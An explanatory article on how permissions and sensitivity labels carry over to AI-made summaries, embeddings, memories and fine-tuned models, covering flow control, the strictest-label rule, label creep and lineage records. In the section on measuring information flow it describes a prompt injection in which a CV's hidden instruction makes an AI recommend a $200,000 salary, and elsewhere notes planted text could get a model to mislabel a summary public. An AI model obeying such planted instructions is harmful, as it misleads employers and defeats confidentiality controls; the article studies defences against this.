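# Permissions and sensitivity labels in what AI derives from restricted data

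## Labels, permissions and the things AI makes from labelled data

Organisations protect their documents, messages and databases with permissions, which determine who may open an item, and sensitivity labels such as Confidential, which indicate how people and software must handle it. Both apply to particular items. AI systems use those items to make new ones, such as a summary of a contract, a search index over a mail archive, a note that an assistant keeps for later conversations, or a model trained on company files. Anything made this way is a *derivative*, or derived artifact, and the items it was made from are its *sources*. A derivative can reveal what its sources contain, but the software that made it determines whether it also has their protection.

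Suppose a company plans to buy a competitor. Its merger memo, labelled Highly Confidential, contains the price the company intends to offer. Two employees, Ana and Ben, may read it. The company also has a price list labelled Internal, which Ana, Ben and a third employee, Carla, may read. The three share an AI assistant that can search, summarise and remember the company's files.

### Labels, permission lists and usage rights

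The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *security label* as a piece of information that represents the security level of an object. In office software, the label is stored in the file's metadata, the descriptive data kept alongside its text. In Microsoft 365, according to Microsoft's *Learn about sensitivity labels*, administrators name the labels and rank them by priority, and each item can have only one of the organisation's labels at a time. Because the label is clear text inside the file, it stays with the file wherever someone saves it, and other vendors' programs can read it.

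Administrators can use a sensitivity label purely as a marking, or they can configure it to add a watermark or encrypt the file. Encryption has its own settings for who may open the file and what they may do with it. The Highly Confidential label on the merger memo may or may not restrict who can open it, depending on how administrators configured the label.

The permission list names the readers. Security engineers usually call it an access control list, which NIST's entry *access control list* defines as a mechanism that enumerates who or what may access a resource. The memo's list names Ana and Ben. Carla may well have access to other Highly Confidential files, but that does not put her on this list.

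A usage right is narrower: it permits one kind of action, such as viewing an item, printing it, forwarding it or copying from it. Microsoft has extended the meaning of two of these rights to cover AI. The right with the code name VIEW lets a person open a document, and lets an AI application offer that person a link to it without summarising the content. EXTRACT lets a person copy data out of the document, and lets the language model read the document and summarise it for whoever asked. Suppose Ana holds both rights on the memo and Ben holds only VIEW. Ben can open the memo and read the offer price with his own eyes, but the assistant should give him a link and no summary. ("Should", because applications vary in how they implement usage rights, and Microsoft advises customers to test the behaviour before they deploy.)

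EXTRACT, then, decides whether the assistant may make a derivative for Ana at all. It leaves open who may read the derivative afterwards.

### Why the label stays behind

Ana asks the assistant for a one-page summary of the memo and the price list. The assistant opens both files using her permissions, and both access checks correctly succeed. It writes a summary that includes the offer price, and Ana saves it as a new document.

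That document has new metadata and a new permission list, while the memo's label stays with the memo. Unless a developer has built a step that copies the label across, the summary has no label or gets the company's default for unlabelled documents, which might be General. Anyone who can open the folder where Ana put the summary can read it. If Carla has access to that folder, she can learn the offer price without ever opening the memo, even though every access check worked correctly.

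Software passes protection along where somebody has designed it to. According to Microsoft, when a user sends an email with the Do Not Forward option, unencrypted Office documents attached to it automatically get the same restrictions. Where Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, supports label inheritance, it selects the highest-priority label among the items it used. But these are features of particular products, and people can easily expect too much of them. For example, Microsoft lets administrators label a whole SharePoint site, which controls access to the site but doesn't label the documents inside it.

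### Access control and flow control

Computer security has long distinguished *access control* from *information-flow control*. Access control determines whether a person or program may open an item, while information-flow control determines where the content may go after that. NIST's catalogue of security controls for information systems describes flow control as regulating where information can travel, "in contrast to who is allowed to access the information". In its example, an object labelled Secret may flow to a destination labelled Secret, but a Top Secret object may not. For the merger memo, access control covers whether Ana may open the file, and flow control would cover whether the offer price may enter a document that Carla can open.

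Access control alone cannot close this gap, because ordinary permission lists, which an item's owner controls, do not limit copying from one object to another. This problem has little to do with AI. Sandhu illustrates it with three users in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (1993). Tom has a confidential file and gives Dick, but not Harry, permission to read it. Dick copies the file. As the copy's creator, he can grant access to anyone, and he grants it to Harry. This can also happen without Dick intending it, if he uses a text editor from Harry that contains hidden code to copy the file and grant Harry access.

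Even without Harry's hidden code, an office assistant is in the same position as the doctored editor. It reads with one person's authority and writes to places that other people can read.

The theory of flow control grew out of work for the US military in the 1970s. D. Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula, at the MITRE Corporation, proposed rules that apply on top of the permission lists and that users cannot switch off. Every file and every running program has a level, written λ. Program *s* may read object *o* only if λ(s) ≥ λ(o), and may write to it only if λ(s) ≤ λ(o), so a program may not read from a higher level or write to a lower one. The ban on writing to a lower level, which they called the star-property, is the rule that matters for derivatives. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell, 1974) explains that a program that can read a secret file and write to a lower one might put secret content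 into the lower one. That file's recorded level would then no longer match its contents, and the system could no longer control the situation accurately. Ana's summary has this problem because it has the default label of General but contains the offer price in its second paragraph.

Bell allowed an exception for trustworthy programs, provided someone first demonstrates that they will not mix material of different levels. People are also exempt. Sandhu explains that a person with a secret clearance may write an unclassified letter because the organisation trusts them to leave the secrets out. Ana may therefore write to Carla about the price list from memory, but the rules apply to an assistant that writes the same note for her. It is hard to see how a language model could qualify for Bell's exemption at present. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers,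 argues that system designers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce their rules outside it.

Levels alone would not protect the memo from Carla if she, too, has clearance for Highly Confidential material. Military labels therefore add categories, often one per project, and a reader needs clearance for the level and for every category on the item. The number of possible labels grows quickly as categories are added. Sandhu cites a military scheme with four levels and eight categories, which allow 1,024 labels, of which the scheme uses 21.

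Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), gave all this a general form. Most access control mechanisms, Denning observed, govern immediate access to an object and ignore the paths that information can take afterwards. The model has a set of objects, a set of processes that move information between them, and a set of security classes. A relation → records which class may flow into which, and an operator ⊕ gives the class of a result from the classes of its inputs. For Ana's summary the requirement is

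class(memo) ⊕ class(price list) → class(summary).

Denning showed that under a few mild assumptions the classes form a *lattice*, an ordering in which any two classes have a single lowest class above them both. The operator ⊕ gives that class. The strictest-label rule follows from this operator, and would make the summary Highly Confidential and open only to Ana and Ben.

The model also allows an object's class to be either fixed or variable with its contents. A shared folder with a fixed class must not hold content that is too sensitive for it. A draft with a variable class can hold that content, but its class must then rise.

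Denning says information flows from one object to another whenever the first affects the value of the second, even if nothing is copied. Suppose b starts at 1 and a program runs the instruction "if a = 0 then set b to 0". Anyone who later finds b still at 1 knows that a is not 0, although the program never copied a. Prose can also reveal information without copying it. A summary that tells Carla the offer is "well above the competitor's current share price" repeats no figure from the memo, but it gives her a rough idea of the offer price.

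Language models make it harder to trace which inputs reached which output. Engineers can do this for a conventional program by following it instruction by instruction. A language model produces its output from its *context*, which is all the text it is given, including the user's request, the documents that the software has fetched and the earlier conversation. Any word of the output may depend on any part of the context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore treats separating information from different sources, once it is inside a model, as an unsolved research problem. Sandhu's advice for programs of unknown behaviour still applies, which is to assume that any content that could have flowed from what a program read to what it wrote did so. To follow that advice, a company needs at least a record of what the model read, which is called the derivative's *lineage*.

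### Summaries, embeddings, memories and fine-tuned models

A routine request to an AI assistant can produce a derivative. Many assistants are now *agents*, which *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes as AI models that act for a user by calling software tools repeatedly in a loop. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a text file. That file then contains the substance of several people's emails, although nobody set out to move restricted content.

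The company's assistant makes four kinds of object from the merger memo and the price list.

To make a *summary*, the language model takes both documents into its context and writes a new text. Anyone who can open the new text can read it.

An *embedding* is a long list of numbers that another model produces to represent the meaning of a passage. A search index uses embeddings to find passages similar to a question. People can't understand the numbers by looking at them, but many indexes also store the original passage.

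A *memory* is a short note that the assistant writes, such as "Ana is working on the merger; the offer price is final". The software adds this note to the context of later conversations, and a person can read it as ordinary text if the product displays it.

Engineers make a *fine-tuned model* by training an existing model further on the company's documents. This changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) or adds a small adapter. Nobody can read the offer price off the weights, but the model's output may include it when someone asks.

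These objects differ in how easily they can be labelled. A summary in a Word file has the same place for a label as the memo. An embedding is typically an entry in a database, so its label has to go in a field next to it, and the search software has to check that field. A fine-tuned model may have no unit smaller than the whole model or its adapter that can be labelled, since training on the memo and training on the price list adjust the same numbers. These objects can also be made from one another. The assistant may index its own summary of the memo or write a memory from it, and the result is then two steps removed from the memo.

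The company has to decide which permissions and labels each of these objects inherits. For example, it must decide whether Carla, who is allowed to read the price list, should be able to read a summary based on the price list and the memo, find that summary in a search, or question a model trained on both.

If Ana deletes the memo, or the company takes Ben off the memo's permission list, the summary, the embeddings, the memory note and the weights still exist because they are separate objects. Revoking access to the source itself can also take time to have effect. A user who has opened an encrypted document receives a use licence from Microsoft's rights-management service and can keep opening the document offline while the licence is valid.

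A file's label may change after AI has summarized it. Once the company announces the merger, it may lower the memo from Highly Confidential to Internal and let Carla read it. Somebody then has to decide whether to lower the label on a summary from the month before too, when that summary may also draw on other files that are still secret. Raising a label is more awkward, because Carla may already have a summary of the price list, with the old label on it, when the company discovers that the list should have been Highly Confidential all along.

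## Which label a derivative should carry

Governments had to decide how to label derivatives long before software could write summaries. When an analyst writes a briefing from secret cables, for example, the briefing is a derivative and someone has to mark it. In the United States, the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the rules for national security information, which it classifies at three levels: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret.

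### The US rule for human authors

Executive Order 13526 distinguishes original from derivative classification. Original classification is the initial decision that information is secret, and only the President, the Vice President and designated officials may make it. Derivative classification applies that decision to a new document that reproduces, extracts or summarises the classified material, and the person who does this needs no classification authority of their own.

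Section 2.1 requires them to identify themselves on the new document, respect the original classification decisions and carry forward the "pertinent" markings. If they drew on several sources, they must also list those sources and use the declassification date of whichever one stays classified longest.

The word "pertinent" gives a human author some discretion. The order requires the agency that writes a classified document to show which portions are classified and at what level, so an analyst can use an unclassified paragraph from a Secret cable in a briefing and keep the briefing unclassified. Whenever practicable, authors must move a small amount of classified material into a separate addendum, or otherwise prepare the product so that it can circulate at the lowest possible level. They also need training every two years that emphasizes avoiding over-classification. If there is significant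 doubt about the level, the lower one applies.

All this depends on the author knowing which paragraph a sentence came from. A careful analyst usually knows, but no one can assume that a language model does when it had the whole cable in its context.

Section 1.7(e) deals with a different problem, compilation. Individually unclassified items may be classified together if the combination reveals an association or relationship that meets the standards for classification and that the separate items don't reveal. A flight schedule, a hotel bill and a list of engineers' specialities might together reveal the site of a weapons test. The author can't carry markings forward from the sources, because they have none. Someone without classification authority who produces information that seems to need classification must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide.

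The order was still in force in August 2026, when the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the National Archives office that oversees the classification system, issued new appeal procedures under it in Notice 2026-05. ISOO's director also wrote in the office's *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026) that the order defines the rules for classification. The order may change, though. The Public Interest Declassification Board (2026), which advises Congress and the President, spent 2025 evaluating structural reforms to how the government manages classified information.

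### What US agencies must do with AI

ISOO's Notice 2026-01, issued on March 30, 2026, prohibits agency staff from entering classified information into an AI system connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to any environment not accredited for such material. A similar ban covers controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret.

These rules cover inputs, and the notice has no rule for marking the system's output or the weights of a model trained on classified files. It describes "open" AI systems, which may update their internal parameters as new information comes in, but doesn't specify a label for the updated parameters. For everything else, it refers agencies to the 2009 order and its regulations.

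An employee who files an AI-written summary is presumably its derivative classifier, and so has to put their name on it, list its sources and carry the markings forward. It is unclear how the employee would work out which markings apply. The system's accreditation doesn't help much, because a system accredited for Secret material may hold the files of twenty Secret projects, and a reader cleared for one of them may have no need to know about the others.

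### The strictest-label rule

Computer security has a more mechanical answer, which is to follow Sandhu's advice and treat everything the model read as pertinent. Write an item's label as a pair: its level λ and its set of permitted readers R. If a system makes z from x and y, the label of z is the *join* of their labels (Denning's ⊕, now usually written ⊔):

(λ(x), R(x)) ⊔ (λ(y), R(y)) = (max(λ(x), λ(y)), R(x) ∩ R(y)).

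The derivative takes the higher of the two levels, and only people who may read both sources may read it. For Ana's summary of the merger memo and the price list this gives

(Highly Confidential, {Ana, Ben}) ⊔ (Internal, {Ana, Ben, Carla}) = (Highly Confidential, {Ana, Ben}).

In this case the derivative carries the memo's own label, but the rule is harder to apply with more than one source. Suppose Ben asks for a summary of the memo and a legal opinion, which is labelled Confidential and which he and Carla may read. The summary is Highly Confidential, and only Ben may read it, although each source has two permitted readers. A system that copied the highest label among the sources would get the level right but could still let Ana read the summary.

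The order in which a system combines its sources does not affect the join. A summary of two summaries therefore gets the same label as a summary made directly from the original documents.

The rule is sound because everyone on the summary's reader list may read every source. The model may have copied a figure, hinted at it, or picked a gloomier adjective because of it, but the summary can't reveal anything about the sources that those readers couldn't have found in the sources themselves. This argument doesn't depend on how the model works, so it holds even if nobody can inspect how the model combines the sources internally.

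The argument requires correct labels on the sources and a complete list of inputs. If engineers have fine-tuned the model on the memo, a summary of only the price list can include the offer price, and a join over the labels of the documents in the context would omit the memo's label.

Several recent designs for AI agents use the join with a broad definition of "input". In the basic scheme of *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), a response takes the labels of all the messages and tool descriptions the model received. *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for agents, joins the labels of everything that goes into a command and stores the joined label with the files the command writes. *SPA* (2026) also counts data that only decided whether a step would run. Under this rule, if the assistant sends Carla a meeting invitation only if the memo gives a signing date, the invitation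 would inherit the memo's label.

The rule still fails under compilation. Say Carla may read three Internal items: the directors' travel calendar, an invoice from a law firm that specialises in takeovers, and a report on the competitor's finances. She asks the assistant what the directors are working on, and it answers that they are probably preparing to buy the competitor. The join of three Internal labels is Internal, and adding more Internal sources can never raise it, because the join depends only on the labels, not the contents.

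In defence of the rule, Carla could have read all three items and drawn the conclusion herself. But she would have had to think of looking at them together, and an assistant that searches everything she may open does this for her in seconds. Under section 1.7(e), an official could decide that the combination is more sensitive than its parts. A company that relies on the join has to add that judgement separately.

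### Label creep

The rule's more familiar defect is that it restricts too much. If an employee has a 90% chance of being allowed to read each of 20 documents, independently of the others, the chance of being allowed to read a summary of all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Sensitivity labels also become stricter as sources are combined. If one document in 20 is Highly Confidential, a summary of 20 documents picked at random has a 64% chance of including at least one such document and therefore having to be labelled Highly Confidential itself.

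| Documents combined | Chance that the employee may read the summary | Chance that the summary is Highly Confidential |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 5% |
| 5 | 59% | 23% |
| 10 | 35% | 40% |
| 20 | 12% | 64% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 92% |

Real permissions are not independent, since colleagues on one team tend to have access to the same files. If the same 90% of staff can read all 20 documents, then 90% can read the summary. If instead ten of the documents each exclude a different tenth of the staff, nobody can read it. The 12% is an illustration, but most differences in permissions between files reduce the share of staff who can read the summary.

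This drift is called *label creep*. It gets worse when derivatives become sources, because a join can tighten a label but never relax it. One Highly Confidential file in a long conversation affects every later answer, every note the assistant saves from those answers, and every future conversation where the software loads those notes. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, call the problem overtaint and describe it as severe because conservative labelling restricts nearly everything downstream and blocks useful information.

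Coarse record-keeping also makes labels stricter than the content requires. *Flowsh* makes two choices that are safe but have this effect. It gives each file a single label, so one restricted line restricts the whole file, and it adds in the label of any file that a command opened but did not read.

If Ana knows before she starts that the summary is for Carla, the assistant can leave out every document that Carla isn't allowed to read. Carla can then be allowed to read the summary, because it draws only on documents that are open to her. This is a sensible default when the audience is known in advance, but people often decide whom to send a text to after they have read it.

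### Regenerating from the sources that mattered

For that harder case, Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues propose in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (2024) that the output keep only the labels of the inputs that influenced it.

Suppose Ana asks what the company charges for a standard licence. The search finds the price list, and also the memo, which mentions licences in passing. The method then has four steps:

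1. The model answers from the full context C. Call the answer y.
2. The software computes the join of all the labels. For each more permissive label, it forms a smaller context C′ from the documents at or below that label, and checks how probable y still is when the model has only C′.
3. If y is nearly as probable as before, the software picks that smaller context and runs the model on it again, which gives a new answer y′.
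4. The user receives y′, with the more permissive label. The software discards y.

The smaller context C′ makes y "nearly as probable" as C does if U(y | C) − U(y | C′) ≤ t, where t is a chosen tolerance and U is the negative of the model's perplexity on y. Perplexity is a standard measure of how improbable a text is under a model. In the licence example, C′ contains only the price list, and the answer is just as probable without the memo, so Carla may read the result. A summary of the merger would fail the check because the offer price is very improbable without the memo.

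The fourth step makes the method safe because y′ comes from a run without the memo. Estimates of influence can be wrong, and a malicious document can manipulate them, but a bad estimate can make y′ a worse answer without putting the memo's content into it. Deleting the memo's label from y because the memo seemed unimportant would not guarantee this. In effect, the method still applies the strictest-label rule, but to a smaller set of inputs.

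Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on two sizes of Llama 2, an open model from 2023. In a synthetic test, each question came with 14 documents, each with its own label, which made about 16,000 combinations of labels possible. The method found exactly the right set of minimal labels for 86% of the questions at both model sizes. When the researchers instead asked the model which documents had mattered, it was right for 2% of the questions at the smaller size and 13% at the larger.

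The other two tests used integrity labels, which mark sources as trusted or untrusted. The join works in the same way, so a mixture counts as untrusted. Among 3,465 questions about news articles, a more permissive label than the join was possible for 647. The smaller model found it for 57% of those and the larger one for only 39%. In 20 agent conversations where improvement was possible, the two models improved on the join in 17 and 19. That is encouraging, but the sample is small and the conversations were hand-written.

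The number of model calls depends on whether the labels can be ranked by strictness. With a single scale from public to secret, the search can stop at the first level where the answer deteriorates. In the worst case, where many labels are incomparable, the number of calls grows exponentially with the number of documents. Company permission lists can come close to this, since neither {Ana, Ben} nor {Ben, Carla} is stricter than the other. An attacker can also stop the system from ever improving the label by flooding the context with distracting untrusted material.

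The text of y′ doesn't depend on the memo, but the decision to release it still leaks a little, because the software compared y′ with an answer that used the memo. If Carla gets ordinary answers to most questions about the competitor and a refusal to one, she can infer that a document she may not read is relevant to that one. *SPA*'s treatment of data that decides which step runs would count this as a flow. Hardly anyone would care about this leak for licence prices, but for a merger, knowing that a relevant restricted file exists may reveal most of the secret.

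### Could the reader have derived it?

Under the join, a person can read a result only if they have permission to read everything the system used. Database research offers a more lenient test, which requires rights only to enough material to derive the result. Abiteboul, Antoine and colleagues (2013), in *Introducing Access Control in Webdamlog*, built this test into a language for sharing data between people's devices and online accounts.

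In their example, a system can obtain a fact F by combining F₁ and F₂, or by taking part of F₃. A reader then needs access to F₃, or to both F₁ and F₂, along with access to the table that contains F. In general, if D₁, D₂ and so on are the different sets of sources that suffice to derive a result, its permitted readers are

(readers of everything in D₁) ∪ (readers of everything in D₂) ∪ …

The join and the derivation test can lead to very different permissions. Suppose the offer price is in the memo, which Ana and Ben may read, and also in the board minutes, which Ben and Carla may read. The assistant reads both and writes the price in a note. Only Ben may see the note under the join, but all three may see it under the derivation test, which seems right because each can already look up the price.

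The test can also be too strict. Abiteboul and colleagues describe a user, Alice, whose rule sends her photos to everyone on her friends list. The derivation of each delivered photo uses the list, so her friend Pete can see it only if he may read the whole list. Alice may well want to share the photos but keep the list private, so the language lets her mark the list as hidden, which removes it from the test. Pete still learns that he is on the list, but Alice has accepted that.

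A database can apply this test because each result comes with an explicit account of how the system derived it, which a page of prose lacks. Nobody can list every way someone could have arrived at Ana's summary, so the nearest practical substitute is to run the request again with only the reader's own files. Regeneration does roughly this for each label. The synthetic questions in that study had the same structure. For example, one could be answered from documents A, B and C or from A and D, and the correct result was both sets. The substitute fails if the model learned the offer price in fine-tuning. The model could then produce the price when given only Carla's files, or no files at all, and the test would wrongly clear her.

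A model trained on several owners' datasets is also awkward to label because it is a new item with no matching policy. *Data Station* (2023) describes a platform on which several organisations let an intermediary run programs over their pooled data. If a program returns some of the original items, as a keyword search does, the platform checks the policies already attached to them. It needs an additional mechanism to handle a model trained on the pooled data. The derivation test also misses compilation, since Carla has rights to the calendar, the invoice and the finance report.

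### Letting a model assign the label

All the rules so far label a derivative according to its sources. An alternative is to read the finished derivative and label it according to what it contains. This could allow a harmless paragraph from a secret file to be released without a second run. It is also the only approach here that could, in principle, detect that three Internal documents together reveal a merger. Another reason to want it is practical, since US government staff spend millions of hours a year on manual classification, according to Gelbard and Hamilton's *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification* (MIT Lincoln Laboratory, September 2025).

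Gelbard and Hamilton trained models on declassified US government documents to predict each document's original classification level. Their best model, DeBERTa, identified just over 70% of the Top Secret documents. Its macro F1 score, an average over the levels that balances missed documents against false alarms, was 0.75. They caution that the training data were limited and that the human labels used as correct answers are uncertain.

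Some classifiers appear more accurate than they are because classification markings were left in the data. *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (Zainab, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) used US diplomatic cables published by WikiLeaks, whose text often contains markings such as "(S)" at the start of a Secret paragraph. A simple word-counting classifier sorted the cables into sensitive and non-sensitive with 99% accuracy when the markings were left in, and 86% after the researchers removed them. The best model they tried reached 89% and still missed about 13% of the sensitive cables. The lower figures are the relevant ones for derivatives, because a newly written summary usually has no leftover markings.

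In *Privacy Conductor*, Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026) tested newer and much larger models, and tested reader lists as well as levels. They wrote 105 labels by hand for documents in a fictional medical clinic, then generated documents to fit them. A fixed program, the gate, read the labels and decided whether each of 24 people could have each document, for a total of 2,520 decisions. The gate made every decision correctly with the handwritten labels. The researchers then had six models from Anthropic and OpenAI write the labels, running one model both with and without extended reasoning.

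The models chose the right sensitivity category for 78% to 86% of the documents. They reproduced the list of permitted roles, such as doctor or billing specialist, for 23% to 80%. As a result, the gate released 9 to 64 documents to people the clinic's policy excluded and refused 26 to 100 legitimate requests. GPT-5.4, which was the best at sensitivity categories and the worst at role lists, caused the fewest wrongful disclosures (9) but the most wrongful refusals (100).

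The labels were also unstable. When the researchers had each model label the same documents five times with identical instructions, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 decisions changed between runs. Taking a majority vote over the five runs helped little, and for one model it led to more wrongful disclosures than any single run. In a separate test on 214 cases from court decisions about HIPAA, the US health privacy law, the most accurate model agreed with the court's ruling in 88% of cases. Most of the cases involved disclosures that the law permitted or didn't cover, but the model would have allowed 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibited.

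The clinic was synthetic and a single annotator wrote the reference labels, so some of the models' apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements. This doesn't affect the instability finding, because the researchers measured instability by comparing each model with itself. Thornton and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that more capable models would fix the reader lists. The text of a medical record shows that it is about a patient's depression, but not whether the clinic has decided to let nurses read such records.

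This is less damaging for derivatives than it sounds, because the reader list can be computed by intersecting the sources' lists, leaving the model to judge only the content. The labeller must still be trusted, though. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts labels and the machinery that propagates them among the components on which a system's security depends, but treats the model as untrusted. If the model may lower labels, security depends on an untrusted component, and a sentence hidden in a source document might cause it to label the summary public. Allowing the model only to raise labels above the join is much safer. A mistake would then cause some inconvenience, and the model might catch a few of the compilations that the join misses.

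The labeller must also be permitted to see the text. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) describes a classifier that runs entirely on an organisation's own computers, because sending documents to a cloud service for labelling creates the exposure that the labels are meant to prevent.

### Measuring how much passed

Under the join, a source that changed one comma counts as much as one that supplied every figure. Štorek and colleagues propose measuring how much a source influenced the output, rather than only whether it did. They slightly change the numbers that represent a passage of input inside the model, then measure how much the probabilities of the next word change. If the probabilities barely change, little information is passing from that passage to the output.

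The quantity is *mutual information*, which measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another. It is too expensive to compute exactly for a large model, so they approximate the model near the given prompt by a simple noisy channel, Y = AU + N. Here U is the random nudge, with variance τ, N is noise, and the matrix A describes how strongly the output responds. The information that such a channel transmits has a closed form:

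I(U; Y) = ½ log det(I + τAAᵀ),

where the I inside the determinant is the identity matrix. If the output ignores the passage, A is zero and so is the result. With a single dimension and logarithms to base 2, τA² = 3 gives one bit and τA² = 15 gives two.

The worked example concerns manipulation, although the same measure applies to confidentiality. A job applicant with two years' experience hides an instruction in a CV telling the AI to recommend them at a salary of $200,000, and the AI does so. The measured flow into its recommendation is 82 bits from the hidden instruction, 27 from the employer's hiring criteria and 16 from the rest of the text. An ordinary label would show only that the recommendation depended on an untrusted CV, which is true of every recommendation, while the measurement shows which passage had the most influence. In tests on three benchmarks, the method caught nearly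 all the harmful flows, and it worked best when a small language model reviewed the passages it had flagged.

Štorek and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that their measure doesn't underestimate the true flow under certain regularity conditions. The guarantee covers only small changes to one particular prompt. It doesn't establish how the summary would have differed if the memo had described a different deal, or none.

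The number of bits disclosed is also a poor measure of harm. If Carla already knows that the offer is a whole number of dollars between 40 and 59 per share, the exact price carries only log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. Whether there is an offer carries at most one bit. A long, harmless description of the competitor's office furniture could carry far more. A company that released everything under ten bits would disclose the two facts it most wanted to keep secret, so someone still has to decide which passages matter before the measurement can help.

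## Recording what a derivative was made from

The join gives the right label only if its list of sources is complete. If the record for Ana's summary includes the price list but not the merger memo, the rule makes the summary Internal and lets Carla read it. Software has to write this record when it makes the derivative, because nobody can reliably work out the sources from the finished text.

### Lineage as a graph

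A lineage record is a directed graph in which each item is a node and arrows lead from each derivative to the items it came from. The arrows never form a loop, because an item can only come from earlier items. The *closure* of the memo is the memo plus everything that leads back to it, such as Ana's summary and any memory note the assistant wrote from the summary.

*PROV-DM* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, supplies a common vocabulary for such graphs. An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file. An *activity* happens over a period of time and uses or generates entities. An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity, and can be a person, an organisation or a program. The assistant's run is an activity that uses two entities, the memo and the price list, and generates a third, the summary. The assistant is an agent acting on behalf of another agent,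 Ana.

The standard distinguishes use from *derivation*, the relation that links the summary directly to the memo. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The activity used that paint, but the painting doesn't derive from it. Derivation also requires some influence, and the standard doesn't specify how to establish it.

### Tables and columns

OpenLineage is an open standard that data-processing tools use to report lineage. In its basic form, each job reports which tables it read, which it wrote and when it ran, and whoever receives the report assumes that every input fed every output. Obuchowski, Moravec and colleagues, in *Toward More Precise Lineage*, point out that this creates false links. If one job copies table A into C and table B into D, the report implies four links when only two exist. For permissions, the false links are safe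 but too restrictive, since C inherits B's label without containing any of B's data.

Column-level lineage is more precise. OpenLineage's *Column Level Lineage Dataset Facet* shows a query that calculates delivery time from the order-time and arrival-time columns. The record links the new column to those two and marks both links as direct, meaning that the output value comes from the input value. A link is indirect if a column affects the result without supplying values to it, for example by filtering or sorting the rows. A list of employees who earn over $200,000 has a direct link to the name column and an indirect one to the salary column. The indirect link matters just as much for permissions, because the list reveals that everyone on it earns over that amount.

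The record can also flag that a step masked its input, for instance by hashing or counting it. Lowering a label automatically because of that flag would be a mistake, because someone can hash every plausible salary and look for a match, and a count over a single employee describes that employee.

Software can produce all this because a query in SQL, the standard database language, specifies the columns it uses. A parser turns the query into a tree and reads the column names from it. This method has trouble when the relevant definition is outside the query. A query may select from a *view* (a stored query that behaves like a table), call a procedure stored in the database, or receive data that another job passed through memory. Obuchowski and colleagues proposed a new record format in which tools can record such links explicitly. OpenLineage now documents it as the successor to the column-level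 format for the relationships the new format covers.

### What to record about a model

Ana's request to "summarise these two files" doesn't specify any columns or operations. The model receives a context and returns an output, with nothing in between for a parser to analyse.

Software can still record the circumstances in which a derivative was made. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) suggests keeping the model's version, exact input and settings, along with any decision that followed. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends the W3C's PROV vocabulary to AI agents, so that prompts and responses can be recorded in the same graph as ordinary files. These records show what the model was given, but it is harder to establish what influenced the output. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) notes that PROV cannot directly express whether a piece of evidence supports or contradicts a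 claim, because finding out requires comparing their contents.

Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, define two rules for choosing a derivative's parents, the items its arrows lead to:

- *Sound lineage* lists every item whose text was in the model's context when it wrote the derivative. This includes new messages, earlier messages that the software added and everything that a search retrieved.
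- *Attributed lineage* lists only the items that some method judges to have influenced the result. In their experiments, these are the three items in the context whose embeddings are closest to the new text.

A sound lineage record treats every input a process used as a source of its output, even if that input contributed nothing. OpenLineage makes the same crude assumption about jobs, but with a language model nobody can safely narrow down the list of sources.

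The rule requires access only to the model's prompts, not its internals. Ameur and colleagues added it to mem0, an open-source memory system for AI agents, with about 140 lines of code. They had to record more than search results, because mem0 also puts the last ten messages into the prompt. An integration that left out those messages would produce incomplete lineage without raising an error.

### Why sound lineage is safe

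If lineage is sound, the company only has to search the memo's closure to find every item that might contain something from the memo. Ameur and colleagues prove this by treating the model as a function W(ctx, θ, ω) of its context, its weights θ and the randomness ω in how it picks words. They assume that the sources are statistically independent, so knowing one reveals nothing about the others. They then show that the combined content of everything outside the closure of the memo, s, is independent of s.

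The proof takes the items in the order in which they came into existence:

1. Any source other than s is independent of s by assumption.
2. Take a derivative d outside the closure. None of its parents can be inside, because d would then be inside too.
3. Since lineage is sound, the context for d contained exactly the content of its parents. The previous steps have already shown that this content doesn't depend on s.
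4. The model computed d from that context, its weights and some randomness, so d doesn't depend on s either.

Step 3 fails under attributed lineage, because the context may have contained a document that the attribution method left out.

Ameur and colleagues state three limits to the result. First, the weights may already contain the information, for example from fine-tuning. Second, another source may contain the same fact. The offer price is also in the board minutes, so a summary of the minutes can reveal it while staying outside the memo's closure. Third, the system's records don't cover copies that someone has already taken out of it. The second limit is probably the most common in an office, where people forward and restate things all day, so the assumption that sources are independent rarely holds exactly.

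The proof also takes the graph as given. If a search always returns the three closest notes, the memo's content affects whether the memo is among them. A text written without the memo may therefore reveal that the memo was a poor match for the question. This leak is small and similar to the one from regenerating an answer without a restricted file.

### Guessing which sources mattered

To compare the two rules, Ameur and colleagues planted 35 invented secrets, such as door codes, in long conversations and had a small language model write summaries and facts from them. The model copied 14 of the secrets exactly into at least one derivative and mentioned the topics of 22. The researchers then made each secret unreadable, along with everything the lineage record linked to it. With attributed lineage, no exact secret survived, but readable notes still mentioned the topics of three. When they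 repeated the test with a larger model, the topics of 13 of 71 secrets survived. With sound lineage, no secret or topic survived in either test, but this required erasing many more notes.

The misses occurred when the model included a secret in a summary of other material. This is hard for any method based on similarity to catch, because one sentence about a merger barely affects the embedding of a page about office leases.

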